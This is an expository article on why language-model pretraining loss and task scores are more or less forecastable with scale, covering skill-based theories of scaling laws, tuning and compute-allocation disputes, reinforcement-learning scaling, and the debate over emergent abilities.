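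Minniti and colleagues tried to rebuild a model from its skills. The model had learned from 300 examples to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. From its training history they extracted 13 candidate skills. Three appeared almost immediately, and the rest appeared in separate periods between roughly steps 250 and 1,500. A network built from these skills had 35.7% of the original model's parameters and matched its top prediction 84.7% of the time. But number naming follows a short list of known rules. They say they have not tested the approach on ordinary text or large language models, and that it is unclear how far the idea of discrete skills extends to complex abilities.

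### Skills that arrive together or gradually

In the quantization model, the order in which a network learns skills depends only on how often text requires them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills might instead form a hierarchy, in which some depend on others. Minniti and colleagues build this into their theory by dividing a skill's frequency by its difficulty given what the network already knows, so a network can learn a rare skill early if it has already learned the skill's components.

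They tested this with 32 tasks that each combined two odd-or-even calculations, one specific to the task and one shared between tasks. On one such task, the loss fell to half a bit when the network learned the specific part and stayed there until it learned the shared part. In another experiment, they varied how often the network saw basic tasks and the more complex tasks built on them. The network learned the basic tasks first when the complex ones were 1.1 times as common, but it learned most of the complex tasks directly when they were five times as common.

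Dependence between skills weakens the averaging argument in the same way that correlation between test questions does. Suppose that a network has learned 1,000 skills and will learn the rest in groups of 100, where the skills in each group depend on one shared component. With a = 0.5, the effective number of unlearned skills falls from about 8,000 to about 80. The next group removes about 5% of the remaining reducible loss, as much as the tenth skill did. A large enough group would make the loss jump. Measured loss curves are smooth, which suggests that groups this large are uncommon at the sizes developers have studied, but doesn't show whether they are uncommon at sizes developers haven't reached.

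Some skills may also improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that it might be simpler to treat scaling as smooth throughout. If skills improve gradually, the loss needs less averaging to look smooth, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that models learn skills abruptly. Evidence of abrupt learning has to come from tokens, weights or tasks, and so far it is strongest for small networks and artificial problems.

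Averaging can still make the loss easier to forecast if skills improve gradually. They will improve at different rates, and some will stall while others speed up. These differences cancel in the same way, and under the same conditions, as differences in the timing of abrupt gains.

### Where the exponent comes from

Averaging many skills doesn't by itself produce a power law. Suppose that text required 1,000 skills equally often, and that each took up the same number of parameters. As the network grew, the reducible loss would fall in a straight line and reach zero at the thousandth skill. Each skill would lower the loss by only 0.1% of its starting value, so the curve would look smooth, but it would not be a power law. In the quantization model, the loss follows a power law because Michaud and colleagues assume that skill frequencies do.

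The result still holds under some changes to the other assumptions. Michaud and colleagues considered a case where tokens that require rarer skills start with a higher loss, so learning those skills reduces the loss on those tokens by more. The overall loss still follows a power law, apart from a logarithmic factor that matters less as the number of skills grows. The exponent depends mainly on how quickly the skill frequencies fall.

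Minniti and colleagues try to explain the frequencies of skills. They model skills as a hierarchy, with a few widely used ones near the root, such as identifying a noun phrase, and many more specialized ones further down, such as fixing a particular kind of program bug. If the number of skills grows with depth and the use of each one shrinks at a matching rate, the frequencies follow a power law. This explanation assumes a particular shape for the hierarchy instead of assuming the frequencies directly.

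Their experiments test the step from task frequencies to loss, using artificial tasks whose frequencies they set. Across networks of ten sizes, the exponents for parameters differed from the predictions by 1.4% to 5.7%. The exponents for data differed by 10% to 27%, but they were fitted only to the middle of each curve, and the results depended on which part was chosen.

Other theories produce power laws without abrupt skills. Sharma and Kaplan assume that natural data varies along far fewer dimensions than its raw format suggests. A larger network can approximate the right answer more finely across all of that data, and the exponent depends on the number of dimensions. Bahri and colleagues extended this account to the amount of training data. Some theories instead study simpler learning systems that can be solved exactly. In these systems, the error is a sum over many patterns learned at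 different rates, and the exponent depends on how quickly the patterns' importance declines. Hutter's earlier theory is closer to the quantization model. In it, a system learns a feature as soon as it has seen one example, and a power law in the features' frequencies gives a power law in the error. Michaud and colleagues point out that this version predicts a much noisier curve than theirs, because whether a rare feature has appeared even once is partly luck.

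Comparing the exponents for parameters and for data could in principle separate some of these theories. The quantization model predicts a data exponent of a/(a+1) when the parameter exponent is a, so the data exponent should always be smaller. Some other theories predict that the two are equal. Michaud and colleagues compared both predictions with published exponents for many kinds of network. In one set of experiments, the data exponent was usually smaller, as the quantization model predicts, and the values from Hoffmann and colleagues were slightly closer to the model's formula than to equality. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the published results overall were too messy to support or contradict the model.

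The question was still open in 2026, when Simon and colleagues, including Michaud, listed the prediction of scaling laws among ten open directions for research.

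## When the loss itself is hard to forecast

A stock index such as the S&P 500 is an average over hundreds of companies. Its current value is known precisely, but nobody can reliably forecast its value a year ahead. A solar eclipse is a single event, yet astronomers already know to the minute when the Moon's shadow will cross Luxor, Egypt, on 2 August 2027.

Averaging share prices over many companies cancels out individual firms' troubles but not the interest rates and recessions that move most shares together. Investors also trade on any pattern they notice, which tends to erase it. Eclipses are predictable because they depend on the motions of three bodies, which follow fixed laws. A quantity is therefore predictable when the causes that act on all of it stay constant or change in a known way. For pretraining loss, those causes include the training text, the network's design and the settings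 of the training program.

### Poorly tuned small models

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training begins. For example, the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size sets how much text the network processes before each step. Developers find good values by trying several configurations (combinations of settings) and keeping the best one.

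Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much of this searching a scaling law requires. They fitted the standard formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its forecasts on models with up to 268 million. With 4 random configurations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

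A bad learning rate worsens a model's predictions on nearly every token, so averaging over more test text would not have corrected the results of the smaller searches. The formula describes the best loss that a model of each size can reach. If the search is too small, each measured loss lies above that best value by a different amount, and the differences can hide the trend.

A short search over configurations is less likely to get near the best achievable loss when the model is small. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of that loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character is a version of the loss that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.) Trying four random configurations therefore gives about a 28% chance of getting that close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Even 0.1 bits is a wide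 margin compared with the forecast errors in the team's most thorough fit, which were typically about 0.004 bits for the 268-million-parameter model.

Larger models are easier to tune partly because fewer settings matter. Lourie and colleagues estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly how many independent ways of changing the settings affect the loss, and found that it fell to one as models grew. By their calculation, which ignores chance differences between runs, a search that takes 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters takes about 14 with one and about 860 with three. They also tried to model how the effect of the settings changes with model size, but without consistent success, so their results describe the sensitivity of small models better than they explain it.

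An earlier survey concluded that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Simon and colleagues expect any general theory of learning to break down in many small-scale cases. The 2026 results suggest that part of the apparent breakdown at small sizes comes from poor tuning.

### How small errors grow

Extrapolation magnifies these tuning errors just as it magnifies measurement errors. The reducible loss follows a straight line on logarithmic scales, and Lourie and colleagues work out how far an error in one measurement moves the line's forecast. Suppose there are four models, each twice the size of the one before, and the line is used to forecast the loss of a model twice as large as the biggest. On these scales, an error in the biggest model's loss shifts the forecast by the same amount, while an error in the smallest model's loss shifts it half as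 much in the opposite direction.

For a model a thousand times larger than the biggest, the same formula multiplies those two errors by 3.7 and −3.2. If a short search leaves the smallest model's reducible loss 1% too high, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast is 3.2% too low.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows the floor, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the fit too. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on separate samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data, but their floors differed widely.

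The best-known scaling law, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has the same weakness. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists its original constants, which include a loss floor of 1.69 nats, and those of a later re-analysis, which put the floor at 1.82. Both versions give a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original gives 1.92 and the re-analysis gives 1.97, a gap of nearly 3%. Further scaling could remove another 0.23 nats from the larger model's loss under the original constants, but only 0.16 under the re-analysis.

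### A disagreement over how to spend compute

Two influential studies reached conflicting conclusions about how developers should divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.5. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would use 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text, while one following Hoffmann would use 10 times as much of each.

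The developers of GPT-3 and several later models followed Kaplan's rule. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for their study, then tested their own rule on a large one, Chinchilla. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, so even a perfect forecast of Gopher's loss would have been for a recipe that used compute inefficiently.

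In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to find out why the studies disagreed. They first reproduced Kaplan's method, leaving out an adjustment that had lowered Kaplan's figure from 0.88 to 0.73. They then changed one thing at a time, using two collections of web text.

| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
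|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate toward the end of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer's settings for each size, at a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so for some small models the best training length was shorter than the warm-up. Kaplan also used such large batches that, at small compute budgets, the best models trained for only a few hundred steps. Hoffmann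 and colleagues had suspected the way the learning rate falls during a run, but correcting that moved the exponent by only about 0.03.

On OpenWebText2, the faulty line in the first row explained 99.8% of the variation in the points, but its 95% range, 0.82 to 0.90, was far from the corrected value. Each flaw affected small models more than large ones, which tilted the line without scattering the points around it. A developer who judged the law by how closely it fitted the data would have had no reason to doubt it.

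Pearce and Song attribute most of the difference to how Kaplan counted parameters. Kaplan left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the network's internal form and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song started from Hoffmann's formula, removed those parameters from the count, and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

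The two explanations differ on how much the training settings matter. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, changing the learning-rate schedule had less effect than changing the count. Porian and colleagues also found that the schedule mattered little, but attribute about half of the gap to the warm-up and the optimizer's settings. Both explanations trace the disagreement to choices that distorted results for small models.

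*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that Hoffmann's rule, which keeps the best number of tokens per parameter constant, holds only if the formula's exponents for parameters and data are about equal. When compute grows a thousandfold, the best ratio rises by about 80% with the original constants but falls by about 16% with the re-analysed ones.

### Changes that move the whole curve

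The successful forecasts of large runs were made using the same training recipe at every model size. The recipe included the mix of text, the network's design, the optimizer (the procedure that turns prediction errors into parameter changes), and rules for adjusting the hyperparameters as models grew. If a developer changes one of these, the loss on nearly every token can change at once, and the old curve no longer applies.

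A design change can complicate a forecast, as Lourie and colleagues found when they compared two versions of the same network. The versions differed in where they placed the normalization layers, which keep the network's numbers within a workable range. Post-norm normalizes after each block of computation, and pre-norm normalizes before it. The team trained both at three sizes, up to 134 million parameters, and pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over that range. When the team let each version have its own floor, however, the fitted curves crossed at some larger size, beyond which post-norm was ahead. When the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The team couldn't tell from the measurements which assumption was right, and recommended pre-norm partly because they trusted the curves most near the sizes they had measured.

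Loss is also harder to forecast when developers reuse training text. The standard formula assumes that every token is new to the model, but developers increasingly have more compute than good text, so they repeat or paraphrase what they have. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on reused text and estimated how many new tokens the reused ones were worth. The value of repetition levelled off. Their fitted constants imply that a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion tokens of text gains as much from ten further passes over it as from 3.7 times as much new text. A developer who counted those passes as new text would underestimate the data-dependent part of the loss by about 30%.

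The ceiling also falls as models grow. By the same constants, unlimited repetition adds the equivalent of at most about 4 extra datasets for the 600-million-parameter model and about 1.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model with the same amount of text per parameter. The second figure extrapolates well beyond the sizes the team trained. The loss is still predictable with reuse, since a formula with the extra terms fits it well, but a curve fitted only to new text would miss the effect.

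Developers can also change the shape of the loss curve by choosing their data. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues argued that the power law arises partly because most new examples in a large random dataset resemble old ones and add little information. In their theoretical model, removing the right examples made the error fall faster than any power law. In their experiments with image classifiers, the error also fell faster than the power law. It was best to keep the hard examples when data was plentiful and the easy ones when it was scarce.

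Researchers working on language models have since often rewritten the training text instead. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rephrasing web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and another in which a mix with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times as fast. With the compute exponent of 0.154, a threefold speed-up cuts reducible loss by 16% and a tenfold one cuts it by 30%. A forecast made before such a change would be off by about that much. Qin and colleagues' own fit suggests that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters or with ample text, so a gain measured on small models may not carry over to a large one.

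Better text also changes how a developer should spend compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites one study that found models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better. Changing the data also changes the task scores that correspond to a given loss.

### One mechanism that shows in the average

Shared shifts can also come from inside the network. A single skill usually affects the loss too little to be visible, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found an exception in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a component that searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Ramsay", an induction head makes "Ramsay" more likely after the next "Mrs". This helps wherever text repeats, as with names, stock phrases and computer code.

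Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the loss curve early in the training of models with two or more layers. Induction heads formed during this short period, and the models gained most of their ability to predict later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump. Removing the heads from small models gave strong evidence that the heads cause much of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that the changes happened together.

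In the terms of the quantization model, this is a skill with so much weight that learning it visibly changes the average loss. It seldom spoils a forecast of final loss, because the bump comes early in training and the finished models in a typical fit are all past it. That would not hold for a fit that mixed one-layer networks with deeper ones, so Lourie and colleagues required at least two layers in their randomly chosen designs. If an equally useful mechanism appeared only in models larger than any in the fit, the forecast would fail, and it might be impossible to tell this in advance from the smaller models' losses.

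### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The natural counterpart to pretraining loss is the mean reward, or the share of problems solved. There are two reasons to expect it to be harder to forecast. Designers choose the rewards by judgment, so equal gains in skill can bring very different gains in reward. The model also learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves.

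Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested such forecasts in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, using small networks rather than language models. They fitted trends to runs of up to 10^17 arithmetic operations and checked them at 10 and 100 times that amount. They averaged scores over 1,024 held-out game instances and trained ten networks with different seeds for each setup. The mean score still extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax the trend line didn't fit even the runs used to draw it.

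They had more success with Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players. They compared every pair of trained networks on the same game instances, counted the higher score on each instance as a win, and turned the win rates into ratings. A rating depends only on which network did better, so a sudden jump in the size of the rewards doesn't distort it. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratings rose steadily, by about 240 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

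At 100 times the compute, the forecasts were about 80 points too high in both games. This error is equivalent to overstating the compute by a factor of more than two, and is much larger than the errors in the best pretraining forecasts. A rating also measures a network only relative to the others in the group, so a developer could forecast it well and still not know what the network can do.

The ranking of two networks also reversed in Craftax, where the larger one beat the smaller at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14, and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the networks first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. Because one skill replaced another, the task didn't require a larger network, and the smaller one could process more experience for the same compute. The researchers conclude that a single scaling law may not hold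 for every task in reinforcement learning.

Results with language models are more encouraging. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted the share of problems solved to an S-shaped curve that rises with compute toward a ceiling. When the team ran its stable recipes for longer, the results closely matched the extrapolations. Other recipes did better with little compute but were projected to fall behind with more, so a developer who picked the early leader could choose the wrong method.

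The ceiling is hard to locate, as the floor is in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the S-shaped curve flattens only after very long runs, so shorter runs don't reliably show where its ceiling is. The study therefore fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute over a limited range. It also found that models with lower pretraining loss solved more problems after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning.

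*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) comes closer to ordinary pretraining because it uses reinforcement learning to improve next-token prediction. The model's accuracy rose with compute along a power law that levels off. The curve was smooth, but the researchers fitted three constants to only six points from a single range of training steps, so we don't know whether it would continue beyond that range.

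## Why the score on a single task is harder to forecast

A task score is a model's result on one benchmark or one kind of problem, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers can try to forecast it from small models, as they do with the loss, but this works for only some tasks. A task may depend on too few skills for their differences to average out, and a strict scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. Many tests also have too few questions to measure small gains.

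### Tasks that depend on a few skills

In the quantization model, the loss is a sum over many skills, each of which a network learns all at once, and the thousandth skill removes only about 0.05% of the remaining loss. A single task may involve very few of those skills. If its questions divide evenly among four skills, the score rises in four steps of 25 points, and a forecaster has to predict when the model will learn each one. If every question requires all four, the score stays near the bottom until the model learns the last one.

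By the same reasoning, a task that draws on many unrelated skills should behave more like the loss. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, covers a huge number of separate facts. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Scores on TriviaQA and seven other tasks rose smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than random guessing until the loss dropped to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

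MMLU covers as much ground as a trivia quiz, so the number of facts involved can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are simply harder. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sudden improvements to the answer format. To score on MMLU, a model has to reply with one of the listed options as well as know the subject. A model that hasn't learned the format fails in all 57 subjects at once, so adding more questions or subjects can't average away the shared variation it causes.

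### Scores that require every step to be right

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of solving the problem is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% adds 11 points to the score. Raising it from there to 99% adds almost 80. Someone who saw only the weaker models' scores would have little reason to expect the second jump.

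The rule also magnifies forecasting errors. If a developer predicts 98% accuracy per step and the model reaches 99%, the predicted score is 82% and the actual score is 90%, so an error of one point per step becomes an error of more than eight points in the score.

A forecaster can sometimes reverse the distortion. Taking the tenth root of a 35% score gives back 90% accuracy per step, which may follow a smoother trend. But this works only if the score is above zero. A model with 50% accuracy per step solves about one problem in a thousand, so it would score zero on a 200-problem test about four times in five. The conversion is also approximate for real problems, which vary in length and rarely have independent steps. A developer who needs the model to finish whole problems still has to convert the forecast back into the strict score, which magnifies the error again.

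### The probability of the wrong answers

In a multiple-choice test, the model usually gets credit if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues broke the calculation of that score into steps and measured how much predictability each step removes (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024).

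Undoing the logarithm in the loss on the right answer gives the probability the model assigned to that answer. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share. The question counts as correct if that share is the largest. The Brier score uses the same shares but is more gradual. It adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better.

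The table shows a made-up question with four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of one tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Right answer's share among the options | 40% | 33% |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Result | Correct | Incorrect |

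The larger model gives the right answer ten times the probability that the smaller one does, so its loss on that answer is much lower. But it has also learned that the tempting answer is plausible, and it now picks that one. A forecaster who predicted that loss perfectly would still have got the result wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and score across the models in a family. A correlation near 1 means that more compute reliably brought a better score on that question. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Converting the log probability to a plain probability didn't change the ranking of the models, so it didn't change any correlation based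 on ranks. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the share again.

The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The measures fell in the same order in at least 82% to 90% of all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation. The Brier score's poor result matters because Schaeffer's earlier work had used it as a smoother alternative to accuracy, but it still depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers.

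Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers don't average out over a whole test, as ordinary measurement errors do. A model gets a question right only if no single wrong answer is more probable than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 on every question. It gets every question right if it gives the three wrong answers 0.2 each, but every question wrong if it gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The total probability of the wrong answers is 0.6 in both cases, so a forecaster couldn't predict the score from the average loss on the right answers and the average probability of the wrong ones.

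These correlations describe single questions, but a developer normally wants to forecast the score on the whole test. Some of the erratic changes on individual questions cancel in the total, so a test's score can be fairly smooth even if the scores on most of its questions aren't. The study shows that the loss on the right answers leaves out information that the score depends on, but it doesn't measure how large the resulting error would be for the whole test.

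One remedy would be to forecast the probability of each wrong option separately. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but that for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such forecasts could be accurate.

### Small tests and Vance's comparison

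A score on a 100-question test can have a standard error of 5 points, so a gain of a few points between two models may be due to chance. This noise was one of the main objections to a well-known test of whether single-task progress can be forecast.

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance tested whether the tasks that improved most between a small model and a medium one also improved most between the medium model and a large one. She expected they would, because easy tasks would improve quickly and hard ones slowly. She used published scores for Gopher and Chinchilla and for Google's PaLM, which came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, PaLM's gains from the first step up in size explained only 4% of the variation in its gains from the second. The results were similar for MMLU's subjects, for 30 tests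 of language understanding, and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla.

Commenters objected that the data were too noisy. Many MMLU subjects have about 100 questions, and MMLU's designers advise against drawing conclusions from single subjects. Vance replied that noise alone would produce a negative correlation. Both gains depend on the medium model's score, so a lucky score on a task makes the first gain look too large and the second too small.

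The argument can be made exact. Suppose that luck adds an independent error with variance s² to every score, and that each task has a true gain that is the same for both steps and varies between tasks with variance v. The correlation between the two measured gains is then:

correlation = (v − s²)/(v + 2s²)

The correlation is −0.5 if the tasks' true gains don't differ (v = 0) and 1 if luck is negligible. It is zero when v equals s². For example, if luck moves each score by about 4 points, true gains that vary between tasks by about 4 points would produce Vance's result. One commenter similarly concluded that a correlation near zero implies enough real signal to offset the noise. Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so exactly in every dataset. The smallest Gopher models did show a negative correlation, as she would expect from scores that were mostly luck.

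Others objected to measuring gains in percentage points, because a model has little room to improve near 0% or 100%. A common correction is to replace a score p with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the gain from 89% to 99% is about six times as large as that from 50% to 60%. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with logits and again found no correlation. Another commenter reported that PaLM's gains were positively correlated, especially on the logit scale, and a third found a closer relationship among the smaller Gopher models when measuring the fall in log error. The choice of scale therefore explains some of the results but not all.

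A better explanation is that each task's score follows an S-shaped curve, which starts to rise at a different model size for each task. One commenter divided the curve into three stages (guessing, improving and levelled off) and listed the ten possible paths through them across three model sizes. Four paths would give a positive correlation, four would give none, and two would give a slightly negative one. In all four positive paths, the medium model is partway up the curve. Vance's medium and large Gopher models differed in size by a factor of 40, and if most tasks rise from guessing to their ceiling within such a gap, three of those four paths become rare. The average correlation would then be close to zero even if every curve were smooth and free of noise.

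On this account, testing models at more closely spaced sizes would reveal trends that Vance's comparison missed. She found that a task's latest gain is a poor guide to its next one, but its scores across many model sizes might be a better guide.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. If such abilities are real, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

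Rylan Schaeffer and his co-authors replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from how researchers measured the abilities. Strict scores such as exact match make gradual progress look sudden, as in the ten-step example, and a test with few questions can give a small model a score of zero even if it occasionally succeeds. When researchers switched to gradual measures, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

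Some jumps persist under gradual measures. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right option, and that probability also began to rise only when the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they caution that a better Brier score doesn't always mean the model has become better at the task. For example, a model that knows nothing and puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an expected Brier score of 1.5, which improves to 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly.

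Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss but present in models with lower loss. This makes forecasts slightly easier because the loss itself is predictable. But the threshold of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokenizer, and the scores of models above that loss could not be used to predict where improvement would begin. A developer whose models all had losses above the threshold would see only scores at the level of guessing.

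Zhao and colleagues think that both sides of the dispute overlook chance differences between training runs. They trained hundreds of small networks of each size on addition, varying only the random seed. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most networks either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

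Variation between seeds can make the same task look smooth or abrupt. A researcher who trains one network per size will see a jump if one network happens to fail and the next larger one happens to succeed. With other seeds, the scores rise almost in a straight line. The most common result at each size jumped sharply, while the average over seeds rose more smoothly.

The split between success and failure didn't come from strict scoring. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and the results still fell into two clusters. They also found that a network needed a minimum size to succeed at all, three layers in one set of experiments and two attention heads per layer in the other. This minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded, so a researcher who trained only one network of each size could easily overestimate it.

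To test larger models without repeating their pretraining, the team took a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it further on a mix of news articles and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mix with different random values. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models scored close to 0% because they didn't produce valid answers. At 10%, some stayed near 0% while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions. At 10%, the smaller model's losses formed two clusters, as its accuracy scores did, and a statistical test for multiple peaks confirmed the split.

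Resetting the last layers only approximates a new pretraining run, and both models are small, so the experiment doesn't show how often large models differ in this way. If they do, a forecaster has to estimate both the chance that a run acquires the ability and the score it will reach if it does. Suppose 70% of runs would score 80% on a task and the rest would score zero. The average would be 56%, but no run would score close to that. A developer who trained the model once would see only one of the two outcomes.

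Neither the metric explanation nor the original idea of a fixed critical size accounts for all the evidence. Some jumps in score disappear under better measures, but others reflect something the model either has or hasn't learned. The second kind is harder to forecast, because no change of scoring rule will reveal the improvement in advance.

### How often a simple law fits

Few of these studies show how many tasks are hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of many sizes. A task's score is easiest to forecast when it follows a straight line against some simple transformation of the pretraining loss, because a developer can then forecast the loss and calculate the score from it. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) came close to such a line. On the other 28, the scores got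 worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

The 39% applies to one collection of models and tasks, and some of the irregular results came from how the experiments were run. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study by Magnusson and colleagues, and three looked different there. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, changed direction in the first study but followed a clean line in the second. One difference was that the first study used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

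The choice of text for measuring the loss mattered too. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead.

A developer can't assume that a task will follow a simple law just because it did in someone else's experiments. Lourie and colleagues describe this unreliability as a feature of current practice and say that better techniques might overcome it.

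### Better forecasting methods

Several newer methods reduce the errors, and they do so by changing either the formula or the information that goes into it.

The usual method has two stages. The developer forecasts the loss, or the model's log probability of the right answers, from compute and then converts it into a task score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the middle step. They fitted a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy:

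−ln Q = A/C^k

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and k are constants fitted separately for each task. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a test with four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20.

This formula gives an S-shaped curve without any special term for a jump. If k is 0.2 and a model's accuracy is 40%, the formula gives 26% with a hundredth of the compute, which is barely better than guessing, and 31% with a tenth. It gives 52% with ten times the compute and 65% with a hundred times.

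The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula to those below a compute threshold. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute on twelve benchmarks. The formula's average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the formula's average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. The two-stage curves often fit the small models more closely but forecast the larger ones less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first stage that the second stage amplifies.

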